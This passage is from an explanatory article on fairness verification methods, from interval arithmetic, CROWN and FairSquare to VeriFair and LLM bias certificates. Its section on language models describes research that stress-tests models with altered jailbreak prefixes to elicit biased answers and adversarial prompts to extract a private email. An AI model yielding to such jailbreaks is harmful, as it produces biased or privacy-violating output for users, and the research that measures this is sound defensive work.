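| 3 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.25 to 0.391 | 0.40 to 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.5625 to 0.625 | 0.25 to 0.316 | 0.40 to 0.56 |

The third halving refutes the 80% rule, even though the ratio could still be almost anything between 0.40 and 0.78.

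### Bounding the output over a box

The calculation in the example is interval arithmetic, which has a rule for each operation in the network. The output of a ReLU unit never decreases when its input increases, so the rule applies the unit to the lower and upper limits separately. The lower limit of a weighted sum is calculated from the lower limit of each feature with a positive weight and the upper limit of each feature with a negative weight.

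Interval arithmetic is fast, but it loses track of how quantities depend on each other. Take a network with the output

max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x) − 0.5

and a box in which x lies between 0 and 1. Both units are on throughout the box, so the output is always 0.5 and the network accepts everyone. Interval arithmetic finds that the first unit outputs between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. It combines them as if the first could be at its lowest while the second is at its highest. The resulting range, from −0.5 to 1.5, leaves the box undecided.

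CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids this by keeping formulas instead of numbers. It computes two linear functions of the features, one that is never above the network's output and one that is never below it. In this example, both functions are (x + 1) − x − 0.5 = 0.5, so CROWN settles the box without splitting it further.

If a unit's input z can be negative or positive, CROWN encloses the unit's bent graph between two straight lines. The upper line is the sloping side of the triangle used in the approximate star method. The lower line is 0 if the range of z extends further below zero than above it, and z if it extends further above. CROWN substitutes these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the features, to bound the output by linear functions of the features. The highest and lowest values of a linear function over a box are simple to find.

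Cutting a box can temporarily make CROWN's bounds worse. Boetius and colleagues give the example of a ReLU unit whose input z lies between −3 and 2. CROWN's lower bound is 0, the unit's true minimum. If a cut narrows the range to between −1 and 2, the lower bound becomes the line z, which has a minimum of −1, a value no ReLU unit can output. They prove that the bounds still converge as boxes shrink, using a cruder method whose bounds always contain CROWN's and never widen when a box gets smaller.

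Interval arithmetic and CROWN both use the network's weights, so an auditor needs white-box access.

### FairSquare: finding boxes with a logic solver

FairSquare (2017) instead finds boxes with a logic solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions. It translates the model and the population distribution into logical conditions for the solver. The unknown values are the limits of a box, and the main condition is that the model accepts every person within those limits.

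For a region defined by x ≥ y and y ≥ 0, the condition becomes

l_x ≤ u_x, l_y ≤ u_y, l_y ≥ 0 and l_x ≥ u_y

Any four numbers that satisfy these inequalities describe a rectangle inside the region. FairSquare calculates the rectangle's probability, adds it to the lower bound, and adds a constraint that the solver's next rectangle must not overlap this one. The same search over the people the model refuses gives the upper bound.

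Without guidance, the solver may return useless boxes, such as single points or regions that contain almost nobody. Albarghouthi and colleagues therefore approximate each feature's density with a step function, so that the solver can handle areas under it with linear arithmetic. FairSquare first searches for boxes in which every feature's range has a high probability, and it lowers this requirement when none are left. A poor approximation slows the search but cannot make the bounds wrong, because FairSquare calculates each box's probability from the true density.

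In the hiring example, FairSquare proved that the ratio was below 0.9, the threshold Albarghouthi and colleagues chose. They then changed the program to count each year of experience five times. This raised the ratio from about 0.48 to about 0.95, and FairSquare proved that the new program passes.

### Branch and bound for acceptance rates

Calling a logic solver for every box is expensive. Boetius and colleagues replace it with branch and bound, a general technique that cuts a problem into parts, calculates bounds for each part and discards the parts that the bounds settle. Their algorithm, PV, works with four probabilities:

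- p₁, that a person is disadvantaged and accepted
- p₂, that a person is disadvantaged
- p₃, that a person is advantaged and accepted
- p₄, that a person is advantaged

The demographic parity ratio is (p₁/p₂) / (p₃/p₄), or p₁p₄/(p₂p₃). For each of the four probabilities, PV starts with one box that contains every possible input, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. It then repeats the following steps:

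1. Choose the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Use interval arithmetic or CROWN to bound the network's output on each of them.
3. Remove every box in which the condition, such as "disadvantaged and accepted", holds for everyone or for no one.
4. Add the probability of the boxes where it holds for everyone to the lower bound, and subtract the probability of those where it holds for no one from the upper bound.
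5. Cut the chosen boxes that are still undecided in two.
6. Combine the bounds on the four probabilities into bounds on the ratio, using interval arithmetic. Stop if the lower bound reaches the threshold or the upper bound falls below it.

Starting with the most probable boxes makes sense because settling them narrows the bounds the most. PV handles many boxes at once and bounds the four probabilities in parallel.

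The cut in step 5 depends on the type of feature. If a feature has two limits, PV cuts in the middle and rounds the new limits if the feature takes whole numbers. For a categorical feature, PV separates one category from the rest. If a feature has no limits, PV cuts first at zero and then moves outwards by doubling, so the unbounded boxes soon contain very few people.

PV also needs a rule for choosing which feature to cut. A simple rule is to cut the feature with the widest range. The version of PV that performed best in the experiments tries a cut on each feature, estimates the new bounds with interval arithmetic and keeps the most promising cut.

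Stopping as soon as the ratio passes is efficient, but it may leave little or no room for errors in the population distribution. Suppose the true rates are 0.50 for the advantaged group and 0.45 for the disadvantaged group. With exact rates, the proof tolerates an error of 2.8% in each group's distribution, as calculated earlier. PV might stop once it has proved that the first rate is at most 0.52 and the second at least 0.42. These bounds prove a ratio of at least 0.807, but the tolerable error is only (0.42 − 0.8 × 0.52)/1.8, or about 0.2%. An auditor who is unsure about the distribution should let the algorithm keep running after it reaches a verdict.

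### Why the bounds are valid, and when the algorithm finishes

The soundness proof uses the fact that interval arithmetic and CROWN never give a range that is too narrow, so PV removes a box only if it has classified it correctly. The boxes do not overlap, so their probabilities add up. The boxes in which the condition always holds lie within the full region where it holds, so their total probability is at most the true probability that it holds. Likewise, the total probability of the boxes in which it never holds is at most the true probability that it fails. Interval arithmetic then gives valid bounds on the ratio.

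This argument applies after every round, so an auditor can stop PV at any time and still have correct bounds. The argument assumes exact arithmetic, since Boetius and colleagues do not deal with rounding errors.

Completeness also requires that the bounds on the output become exact as a box shrinks to a point, and that PV eventually cut every feature and choose every box with positive probability. Under these conditions, the probability of the undecided boxes approaches zero and the bounds on the ratio converge to the true value. If the true ratio is 0.81 or 0.79, the bounds will eventually exclude 0.8 and PV will return a verdict.

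If the ratio is exactly 0.8, the network passes, but PV may never prove it. The lower bound can rise to 0.79, 0.799 and 0.7999 without reaching 0.8, while the upper bound stays at or above 0.8. Boetius and colleagues therefore exclude exact equality from their completeness theorem. They also exclude networks whose output is exactly zero for a share of the population, because PV might never be able to classify the boxes there as accepted or rejected.

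They consider the restriction mild because the auditor can ask for a slightly higher ratio, such as 0.8001. PV would then eventually report that a network with a ratio of exactly 0.8 fails the stricter test. Exact equality is more likely if the auditor demands a ratio of at least 1. For example, a model that ignores sex has a ratio of exactly 1 when all features in the population are independent of sex. If every feature has a limited number of possible values, equality causes no difficulty in principle, because PV can keep cutting until each box contains a single combination of values.

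The theorem gives no upper limit on PV's running time. It also does not cover the best-performing rule for choosing which feature to cut, because that rule might never choose some features. Boetius and colleagues restore the guarantee by periodically cutting the widest feature, and report similar speed.

### Speed and verdicts on FairSquare's benchmark

Boetius and colleagues compared PV with FairSquare on three tiny networks, each with one or two units, that predict whether a person has a high salary. They tested each network with the three population distributions from FairSquare's benchmark and two properties, making 18 cases. One property was demographic parity, and the other was demographic parity among people aged 18 or over, whom the benchmark treats as qualified. Both used a threshold of 0.85.

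PV solved all 18 cases on a ten-year-old desktop computer. FairSquare solved 14 within the 15-minute limit. On those 14, PV took a median of 4 seconds and a maximum of 17 seconds, compared with 44 and 657 seconds for FairSquare. The four cases that FairSquare did not solve in time all involved the largest network, which has two units and uses age, education and capital gains.

Every network passed in all 18 cases. But the distributions include impossible people, such as those with negative ages, so Boetius and colleagues repeated the tests with each feature restricted to a realistic range. The table shows the results for the largest network.

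| Property | Population distribution | PV's time | FairSquare's time | Original verdict | Verdict with realistic ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Independent features | 2 s | 451 s | Fair | Fair |
| Demographic parity | Bayesian network | 4 s | Over 900 s | Fair | Unfair |
| Demographic parity | Bayesian network with constraint | 5 s | Over 900 s | Fair | Unfair |
| Parity among qualified people | Independent features | 1 s | 657 s | Fair | Fair |
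| Parity among qualified people | Bayesian network | 40 s | Over 900 s | Fair | Unfair |
| Parity among qualified people | Bayesian network with constraint | 56 s | Over 900 s | Fair | Undecided after 900 s |

In three cases, the verdict thus changed from provably fair to provably unfair. The undecided case shows that running time also depends on how the population is distributed. Boetius and colleagues explain that the network's decision boundary is probably complicated in a region with few people under the original distribution but many under the realistic one.

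The bounds narrow as the computation runs longer. Boetius and colleagues bounded how often one of the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks violates a safety rule. After ten seconds they knew the rate was between 0.17% and 2.92%, after a minute between 0.61% and 2.26%, and after an hour between 1.12% and 1.75%. Running for an hour instead of a minute took 60 times as long but narrowed the gap between the bounds by a factor of only 2.6. Another tool needed almost nine hours on a faster computer to find the exact rate, 1.43%.

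On another set of ACAS Xu problems, PV took 21 seconds on average, while SpaceScanner, which divides the input space into polytopes, had a published average of 33 minutes on better hardware. Only two of the five inputs varied in this test, and the tools started from different reference inputs because the original training data are not public.

### How the number of inputs affects running time

FairSquare's benchmark has too few input variables to show the limits of PV, so Boetius and colleagues created MiniACSIncome. It contains about 100,000 records from a 2018 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The smallest version uses only sex as an input. Later versions add type of employer, education, weekly working hours, marital status, race, relationship to the head of the household and finally age. For each version, they trained a network with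 ten units and used PV to check demographic parity between the sexes.

Each feature has a limited number of values, so running the network on every combination also gives the exact ratio. Four features have 38,000 combinations, and eight have 2.4 billion. Trying every combination was faster than PV for up to three features and slower after that. PV solved the seven-feature version in less than 30 minutes but did not finish the eight-feature version within an hour.

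In tests with four features, PV's running time stayed roughly the same as Boetius and colleagues increased the network's size, up to 10,000 units in a single layer or ten layers of ten units each. Unlike the exact star method, PV splits only the features, so a larger network mainly makes each calculation of bounds take longer.

How well PV works depends on how much of the input space lies near the decision boundary. Suppose the boundary is a slanted flat surface that involves all d continuous features. Halving the width of the boxes roughly halves the undecided probability but multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2^(d−1). This factor is 1 for one feature, which is why the halving example never had more than one undecided box per group. It is 2 for two features and 128 for eight.

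The MiniACSIncome results do not show that network size never matters, because the larger networks were no more accurate than the small ones and their decision boundaries may have been just as simple. Boetius and colleagues say that testing the effect of size properly would require a dataset where large networks outperform small ones.

Leading verifiers for other properties often split on whether a unit is on or off instead of splitting the ranges of input features. Boetius and colleagues consider this approach promising, but it produces regions with slanted sides, whose probabilities again take a lot of computation.

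### Why no known method is fast for every network

Computing acceptance rates is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. Boetius and colleagues derive this from a 2023 proof by Marzari and colleagues about networks with evenly distributed inputs. No known method solves such problems in time that grows only as a power of their size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

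A small network illustrates the connection. Let a, b and c be yes/no features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and consider the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)". A network can represent it by accepting when

0.5 − max(0, 1 − a − b) − max(0, a − c) ≥ 0

The first unit outputs 1 only if "a or b" is false, and the second only if "not a or c" is false, so the network accepts exactly the combinations that make the formula true. If all eight combinations are equally likely, its acceptance rate is 0.5, so the formula has 0.5 × 8 = 4 solutions. The same construction works for longer formulas, with one unit for each bracket. A method that quickly computed every network's acceptance rate would therefore quickly count the solutions of every such formula.

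Checking only whether the acceptance rate reaches a threshold is still hard. With n yes/no features, an auditor could find the exact number of accepted inputs by checking n + 1 thresholds, each chosen to halve the range of possible counts.

Albarghouthi and colleagues note that even the simpler problem of calculating the volume of a region defined by linear inequalities is #P-hard, which is an obstacle for methods that use either boxes or polytopes. But this hardness concerns the worst case, and PV can still solve the problem for some networks, such as the MiniACSIncome network with seven features. Vidal and Ferry, discussing the related class of NP-hard problems, report that solvers for optimization problems with whole-number variables have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

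### Faster methods for linear models

Simpler models allow other shortcuts. A linear classifier accepts a person if a weighted sum of their features reaches a threshold. Justicia, a 2021 tool by Ghosh, Basu and Meel, turns such a model into a logical formula in which some variables are random, and calculates the probability that the formula is true. Their paper *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models* (2022) replaces this with a more direct method, FVGM.

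FVGM processes the features one at a time, tracking how much of the threshold remains. Combinations that leave the same remainder share the rest of the calculation. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, the model accepts if P + Q + R − S is at least 2. P is the protected attribute, and Q, R and S are yes/no features that equal 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. People with P = 1 need Q + R − S to be at least 1, and their acceptance rate is 0.55. People with P = 0 need it to be at least 2, and their rate is 0.14.

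FVGM can also use a Bayesian network. If Q has a probability of 0.6 when P = 1 and 0.3 when P = 0, the two acceptance rates become 0.65 and about 0.11, and the ratio between them falls from 0.25 to 0.16. Using a Bayesian network makes FVGM slower, because it must try every combination of the features that the network connects.

Ghosh and colleagues tested four tools on 100 problems from five data sets, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. FVGM solved all 100, the sampling tool VeriFair more than 90, Justicia about 80 and FairSquare at most five. They also created problems for which they could calculate the ratio directly. With five features and one common type of linear classifier, the true ratio averaged 0.089. FVGM's average was 0.094, while the other tools gave at least 0.233.

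Ghosh and colleagues attribute the larger errors to ignoring correlations between features. Ignoring them is a flaw in the population distribution rather than in the calculation. FairSquare accepts Bayesian networks, which can represent these correlations, so an auditor could give it a better distribution.

FVGM divides each continuous feature into at most ten ranges, replaces the values in each range with their average, and rounds the model's weights. Its calculation is exact for this simplified model, but it doesn't bound the difference between the simplified model and the original. Its results for models with continuous features are therefore estimates, whereas PV's bounds apply to the original network.

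### Cutting near the decision boundary

Halving a box ignores where the decision boundary runs. In the one-feature network, a first cut at 0.4 would have settled group 0's acceptance rate. In 2026, Li and colleagues proposed using samples to choose the cuts. Their method takes the undecided box with the highest probability, runs the network on points inside it and keeps mostly those close to the boundary. It then fits a regression tree to these points, which divides the box by cuts on single features so that points with similar outputs end up together. CROWN checks each resulting box, or "probabilistic hull".

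The method uses the samples only to choose where to split the input space, so an unlucky sample slows it down but does not make the bounds wrong. CROWN needs the network's weights, so Li and colleagues' statement that they need the network only as a black box is true only of the sampling.

On nine ACAS Xu networks, the method finished in 47 to 386 seconds and left 1.5% to 7.6% of the probability undecided. Basic branch and bound did not finish any of them within two hours. The branch-and-bound version used in this comparison always cuts the widest feature. Boetius and colleagues tested a better version, so the method's advantage over PV at its best is unknown.

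Networks with more inputs remained a problem. On nine-input networks that control a simulated rocket landing, the method left between 8% and 65% of the probability undecided. Proving that acceptance rates of 0.50 and 0.45 satisfy the 80% rule may require an undecided share of less than 2.8% in each group.

Li and colleagues tested their method only on aircraft and rocket controllers. They also assume that the inputs are normally distributed, which suits sensor noise but not features such as marital status or type of employer. A fairness auditor would have to extend the method to categorical features or run it separately for every combination of categories.

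## Sampling from a population distribution instead of a test set

An auditor with a population distribution can draw artificial people from it, run the model on each one and count how many it accepts, without having to work out which regions of the input space the model accepts. VeriFair, a tool introduced in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019), works this way.

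This kind of sampling can cover people whom a test sample misses. In the urban and rural example, if the population distribution makes 20% of group B rural, about 20% of the artificial members generated for group B would be rural. The estimated ratio would then approach the true 0.76 instead of the 0.90 measured on the test sample. The test sample missed rural members because of where its records came from, not because the model was run on one record at a time.

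VeriFair and the method of Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues both take an external distribution as input, but they calculate the probability differently. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues blur the distinction between sampling from a distribution and sampling from a test set when they cite the VeriFair paper as an example of work that "uses the input data and samples the network" and contrast it with their own use of external distributions. In practice, neither group used outside population data, since Bastani and colleagues, who developed VeriFair, also worked with distributions fitted to data sets, including FairSquare's.

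### How VeriFair reaches a verdict

VeriFair needs only black-box access to the machine-learning model and the population distribution. It only has to sample people from the distribution, so the distribution can be a generative model that has no formula for the probability of a region.

Bastani and colleagues illustrate the method with a variant of the earlier hiring program. It offers a job to anyone who attended a top-five college or has more than five years of experience. Men and women have the same distribution of college ranks, with mean 25 and standard deviation 10. Men average 15 years of experience and women 10, with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups. The exact acceptance rates are 97.8% for men and 84.5% for women, so the ratio is 0.86 and the program passes the 80% rule. VeriFair reaches the same verdict without analyzing the program:

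1. Draw an artificial member of each group and run the model on both.
2. Update each group's estimated acceptance rate.
3. Calculate an interval around each rate that allows for repeated looks at the results.
4. Combine the two intervals into an interval for the ratio.
5. Stop if the whole interval is on one side of the threshold. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The auditor chooses Δ, the highest acceptable probability of a wrong verdict. VeriFair assigns half of Δ to each group's interval, because the verdict can be wrong if either interval does not contain the true rate.

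### Allowing for repeated looks

Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the intervals for test samples, assumes that the auditor fixes the number of records in advance. But the number needed depends on how close the ratio is to the threshold, which the auditor does not yet know. If the auditor instead calculates the interval after every draw and stops once it clears the threshold, each calculation adds another chance of a misleading interval. With two intervals at 95% confidence, the probability that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%. An auditor who kept drawing records and recalculating forever would eventually get an interval that excludes the true rate, unless that rate was exactly 0 or 1.

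VeriFair uses an adaptive inequality, based on work by Zhao and colleagues from 2016. After n draws from a group, the half-width of the interval is

ε(δ, n) = √((0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) ln(24/δ)) / n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated rate is within ε of the true rate when sampling stops, even if the results determined when to stop. The first term widens the interval to account for checking the results repeatedly. It grows slowly, from about 2.7 at 10,000 draws to 3.2 at a billion. For a δ of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 10,000 draws, the interval is about 20% wider than Hoeffding's.

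Abraham Wald's sequential test from 1945 also collects data until the answer is clear. It distinguishes two possibilities separated by a gap, such as a rate of at most 0.49 and a rate of at least 0.51. Bastani and colleagues did not use it because they needed to test against a single threshold and to assess a ratio of two rates.

An audit that samples people until the answer is clear needs an unlimited supply of them. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 16* (2024) notes that auditors often have a fixed test set, and an audit with a fixed number of records can end without a clear answer. With a population distribution, an auditor can generate and test as many artificial people as time allows.

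### From two rates to a ratio

Let a be the estimated rate for the advantaged group, b the rate for the disadvantaged group and ε the half-width of both intervals. VeriFair bounds the error in the ratio b/a by

ε/a + ε(b + ε) / (a(a − ε))

The first term comes from the error in b and the second from the error in a. Suppose the estimates are a = 0.50 and b = 0.45, and the auditor chooses Δ = 10⁻¹⁰, so δ is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for each group.

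| Draws per group | Half-width for each rate | Error in the ratio | Interval for the ratio | Verdict on the 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.042 | 0.17 | 0.73 to 1.07 | Undecided |
| 40,000 | 0.021 | 0.084 | 0.82 to 0.98 | Passes |

VeriFair would stop at about 28,400 draws per group, when the half-width falls to 0.025 and the error in the ratio to 0.10. Its error formula is slightly conservative, and dividing the lowest plausible value of b by the highest plausible value of a would let it stop at about 23,000.

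The next table shows how the number of draws depends on the true ratio and the chance of error, assuming that the estimates equal the true rates. In a real run, random variation in the estimates would shift the stopping point somewhat.

| True rates | True ratio | Draws per group, Δ = 5% | Draws per group, Δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.45 | 0.90 | 10,500 | 28,400 |
| 0.50 and 0.38 | 0.76 | 54,000 | 145,000 |
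| 0.50 and 0.41 | 0.82 | 228,000 | 606,000 |
| 0.50 and 0.4005 | 0.801 | 91 million | 235 million |

VeriFair takes less than three times as much work when the chance of error, δ, is made 500 million times smaller, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Distance from the threshold has a much larger effect, since halving it roughly quadruples the number of samples. VeriFair may never stop if the true ratio is exactly 0.8, or if the advantaged group's acceptance rate is zero, which makes the ratio undefined. Bastani and colleagues prove that it stops with probability 1 in all other cases.

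As with branch and bound, stopping at the first verdict leaves little room for error in the population distribution. After 28,400 draws, the result in the first row tolerates an error of only about 0.3% in each group's distribution. Tolerating a 2% error would take about 296,000 draws per group. Because the inequality is adaptive, the auditor can keep sampling after the first verdict without weakening the guarantee.

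### VeriFair and FairSquare on the same problems

Bastani and colleagues ran VeriFair and FairSquare on FairSquare's 39 problems, which combine 13 income classifiers with three population distributions. They used a threshold of 0.85, a time limit of 15 minutes and a Δ of 10⁻¹⁰. VeriFair solved all 39 problems, each in at most 190 seconds, while FairSquare ran out of time on four. VeriFair was faster on 30 problems. Eight of the nine on which FairSquare was faster used independent features, the simplest distribution.

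VeriFair's verdicts fill the gaps in the earlier table of FairSquare's results:

| Population distribution | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 13 | 0 |
| Bayesian network | 6 | 7 |
| Bayesian network with constraint | 6 | 7 |

Seven of the 13 classifiers pass or fail depending on the population distribution, even though each verdict has at most a one-in-ten-billion chance of being wrong for the distribution used to reach it.

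The estimates used about 4,800 to 524,000 people per problem. VeriFair generated roughly five times as many because it uses rejection sampling, which draws people from the whole distribution and discards those who do not meet the conditions in the fairness property. This becomes slow when a group is rare. If one person in a thousand belongs to the group, collecting 28,400 members means generating about 28 million people. An auditor can avoid this waste by writing a separate distribution for each group.

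VeriFair's running time depends mainly on how long it takes to generate a person and run the model. When Bastani and colleagues translated two of the problems from Python to C++, the time fell from 120 to 0.40 seconds on one and from 190 to 0.58 seconds on the other. Translation would not help FairSquare, which never runs the program.

Later sound methods have narrowed the speed gap with sampling. VeriFair took 88 and 111 seconds to check the benchmark's largest neural network with the two Bayesian networks, while the branch-and-bound algorithm of Boetius and colleagues took 4 and 5 seconds. These times come from different computers, and a compiled version of VeriFair would probably have been faster, but sampling is no longer the only practical choice for models of this size.

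VeriFair can also check other definitions of fairness. Path-specific causal fairness allows the protected attribute to affect a decision through chosen features but not in other ways. Bastani and colleagues chose years of education, so the test estimates how women would fare if their education followed the pattern for men. Three of the income classifiers passed in less than nine seconds each, including two that had failed demographic parity on the same population distribution. The two tests differ in strictness, however, because the causal one limits the difference between two rates instead of their ratio.

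### A network with millions of parameters

FairSquare's benchmark problems are too small to show what sampling can do, so Bastani and colleagues used Quick Draw, a collection of sketches from many countries. Their classifier is a recurrent neural network, which processes a drawing stroke by stroke and decides whether it shows a dog. Two generative models produce artificial dog sketches, one trained on drawings from the United States and the other on drawings from elsewhere. The classifier and generator together have more than 16 million parameters. FairSquare cannot analyze this classifier because it cannot handle programs with loops.

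The property was equal opportunity, which required the classifier to recognize dogs from other countries at least 0.85 times as often as dogs from the United States. The true ratio was about 0.59, so the classifier failed. With Δ = 10⁻¹⁰, VeriFair stopped after 28,000 samples and 606 seconds. With Δ = 10⁻⁵, it took half as many samples and half the time.

That ratio describes generated sketches. If the second generator produces less recognizable dogs than people outside the United States draw, the classifier will miss more of them, and a fault in the population distribution will look like unfairness in the classifier. VeriFair cannot distinguish the two. An auditor could investigate by running the classifier on real drawings from both groups.

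Bastani and colleagues also varied the threshold, using Δ = 10⁻⁵. With the threshold at 0.60, just above the true ratio, VeriFair took 84 hours to report that the classifier failed. At 0.59, it had not finished when they stopped it after 96 hours. This is a practical example of the problem in the last row of the table of draws.

### What a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of error means

Before the audit begins, VeriFair has a probability of at most Δ of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that it returns the wrong verdict. This is not the probability that the model is unfair, because the model either passes or fails for the given population distribution. Bastani and colleagues say that winning the Powerball lottery, which they give a probability of roughly 3 × 10⁻⁹, is three times as likely as a VeriFair error at 10⁻¹⁰, but it is 30 times as likely.

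A sound proof corresponds to an error probability of Δ = 0. Boetius and colleagues argue that bounds that hold with certainty are preferable to confidence intervals in high-risk applications such as education, medicine, autonomous driving and flight. There is little reason to disagree when both methods finish in reasonable time, because a sound method needs no random draws, so nobody has to trust that the draws were independent or that the developer reported every run. With Δ = 5%, a dishonest developer could rerun the audit with fresh draws until a failing model passed, which might take only about 20 attempts. A smaller Δ makes this much harder. At Δ = 10⁻¹⁰, even a billion attempts would have at most a 10% chance of success.

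The case for proof over sampling is strongest when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that an aircraft controller fails less than once in a billion cases, an auditor would need about three billion draws without a failure. A sound method might show the same thing by proving that whole regions of inputs are safe. Group fairness, however, usually concerns acceptance rates of several percent or more, which a few hundred thousand draws can estimate well.

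For group fairness, the remaining chance of sampling error is also tiny compared with other sources of doubt. A regulator who audited a million models, each with an error probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰, would have at most one chance in 10,000 of getting any wrong verdict from unlucky draws. Programming mistakes and errors in the population distribution can invalidate both sound proofs and sampled results. A sampled result for a realistic distribution is usually better evidence about the population than a sound proof for a crude one.

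Bastani and colleagues also suggest running VeriFair on real people as they arrive, so that the auditor does not need an artificial distribution. The result then applies to the people who use the system, as long as they keep arriving independently from the same population. However, an unfair model may make decisions about thousands of people before VeriFair detects the problem.

### Bias certificates for large language models

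Large language models, which generate text in response to a prompt, are too big for the region-based methods in the previous sections, and many companies keep their models' weights secret. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, therefore use sampling. Their tool, LLMCert-B, starts with a set of prompts that differ only in a demographic word, such as one asking the model to complete a sentence about a man's profession and another asking the same about a woman's. It then repeats four steps:

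1. Draw a random prefix and put it in front of every prompt in the set.
2. Send each prompt to the model separately.
3. Use an automatic detector to decide whether the responses show bias.
4. Record the set as biased or unbiased.

After 50 repetitions, LLMCert-B calculates a 95% interval for the probability of an unbiased result. It uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which is designed for yes/no outcomes. Like Hoeffding's inequality, this method is valid for small samples if their size is fixed in advance.

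The prefixes come from three distributions. The first produces random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The second mixes and alters known jailbreaks, instructions written to get around a model's safety training. The third adds noise to a jailbreak's numerical representation inside the model, so it works only for openly released models.

The table gives results for 250 prompt sets about gender and professions. The first two columns show the share of unbiased results in an ordinary test with fixed prompts, and the last two show the average lower and upper limits of the certificates. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

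| Model | No prefix | One fixed jailbreak | Random prefixes | Mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.00 |

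A fixed list of prompts can miss biased behavior. GPT-4 gave almost no biased responses with or without the original jailbreak, but it gave noticeably more with altered versions of the same jailbreak. Drawing from a wider distribution revealed this problem, which resembles a coverage gap in a test sample.

The guarantees are much weaker than VeriFair's. With 50 draws, the best possible interval runs from about 0.93 to 1, which is too wide to distinguish a model that is never biased from one that is biased in 2% of cases. Raising the lower limit to 0.99 would take 368 draws with no biased results. At 95% confidence, about 12 of the 250 certificates for each model and type of prefix could be wrong. A user can change both the number of draws and the confidence level.

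Drawing more samples would not correct the bias detector's errors. The detector for the gender prompts agreed with human judgments in 76% of cases. The interval therefore bounds how often the detector classifies a response as unbiased, which may differ from how often a person would. Refusals can also count as unbiased, and Chaudhary and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-4 on prompts about race, often did well because they declined to answer.

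Two responses can also differ for reasons other than the demographic word. *Compared to What?* (2026) criticizes tests that attribute every difference to that word and proposes harmless paraphrases as a baseline. Suppose changing "man" to "woman" alters a model's answer in 8% of cases, but rewording the prompt with the same meaning alters it in 7%. Most of the apparent gender effect could then be general sensitivity to wording.

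### A language for prompt distributions

In *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the successor to LLMCert-B, the user writes the distribution as a short program that specifies how to draw a prompt, which model to query and how to judge the response. The software runs the program repeatedly and calculates the interval. Lumos's language can also express the earlier bias certificate and safety tests over several turns of conversation.

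The intervals are valid only if the runs are independent and follow the same distribution. *Lumos* therefore requires that the tools a program calls keep no memory between runs and do not change during the audit. For example, if another language model judges the responses, it must start a new session each time. This requirement also makes commercial models difficult to audit, because a company might update its model halfway through.

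Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues argue that black-box sampling provides the strongest guarantees attainable for language models in real use, because white-box verifiers do not scale to such models, lose too much precision and require weights that outsiders cannot get. The claim is plausible for a whole distribution of prompts, but one of their own experiments relied on sampling for only part of its guarantee. For each sampled prompt, a deterministic verifier bounded the probability that the model would reveal a private email address, across all the responses it might generate. Sampling was necessary only to generalize from those prompts to the distribution. They found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3, a small open model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing the information under adversarial prompts. An auditor could in principle combine the methods in the same way for bias.

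### What a prompt distribution represents

Each bias certificate covers a population of prompts rather than people. That population is a single set of questions with varying prefixes, which is why Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues call the specifications "local". The mixed jailbreaks might represent someone who tries many variations on a known attack, but the researchers chose how often each variation occurs. An interval of 0.80 to 0.96 for GPT-4 therefore does not mean that 80% to 96% of its users would get unbiased answers.

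Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues advise developers to use prompts that are common in their own applications. If a company drew prompts at random from its logs, the distribution would represent its current users but leave out people who do not use the product yet. A customer-service log from one country would also be weak evidence of how people in another country phrase their questions.

These certificates measure something closer to individual fairness, averaged over prompts, than to demographic parity, because every draw presents the same request for each group. This would be true even if the prompts were representative. A language model that screens job applications could treat identical CVs the same way and still select men more often than women, because the CVs of real men and women differ. To estimate the demographic parity ratio, an auditor would need to draw realistic CVs separately for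 each group, run the model on them and compare the acceptance rates, as VeriFair does.

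## Fairness proofs that need no distribution

Strict individual fairness requires a model to give the same decision to any two people who differ only in the protected attribute. The language-model certificates in the previous section estimate how often something similar holds for prompts drawn from a distribution. A verifier can instead try to prove strict individual fairness for every possible input, regardless of how common each input is.

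### Comparing two copies of a network

The verifier gives two copies of the network the same features x but different values of the protected attribute, a and a′. It then searches for an x that makes the copies disagree:

M(x, a) ≠ M(x, a′)

Any such x is a counterexample. If a sound method proves that none exists, the network is individually fair.

The one-feature network from the earlier sections shows what the search involves. For a test score x, its two copies compute

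y₀ = max(0, 2x − 0.4) − 0.4

y₁ = max(0, 2x − 0.4) − 0.6

and each copy accepts if its result is at least zero. At x = 0.45 the results are 0.1 and −0.1, so the network accepts a member of group 0 and refuses an identical member of group 1.

Most neural-network verifiers check robustness rather than fairness. Robustness means that small changes to one input leave the decision unchanged. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) point out in *FairQuant* that extending this check to all inputs would require the network to give everyone the same decision. Individual fairness allows different decisions for people with different features, so the verifier has to compare people in pairs.

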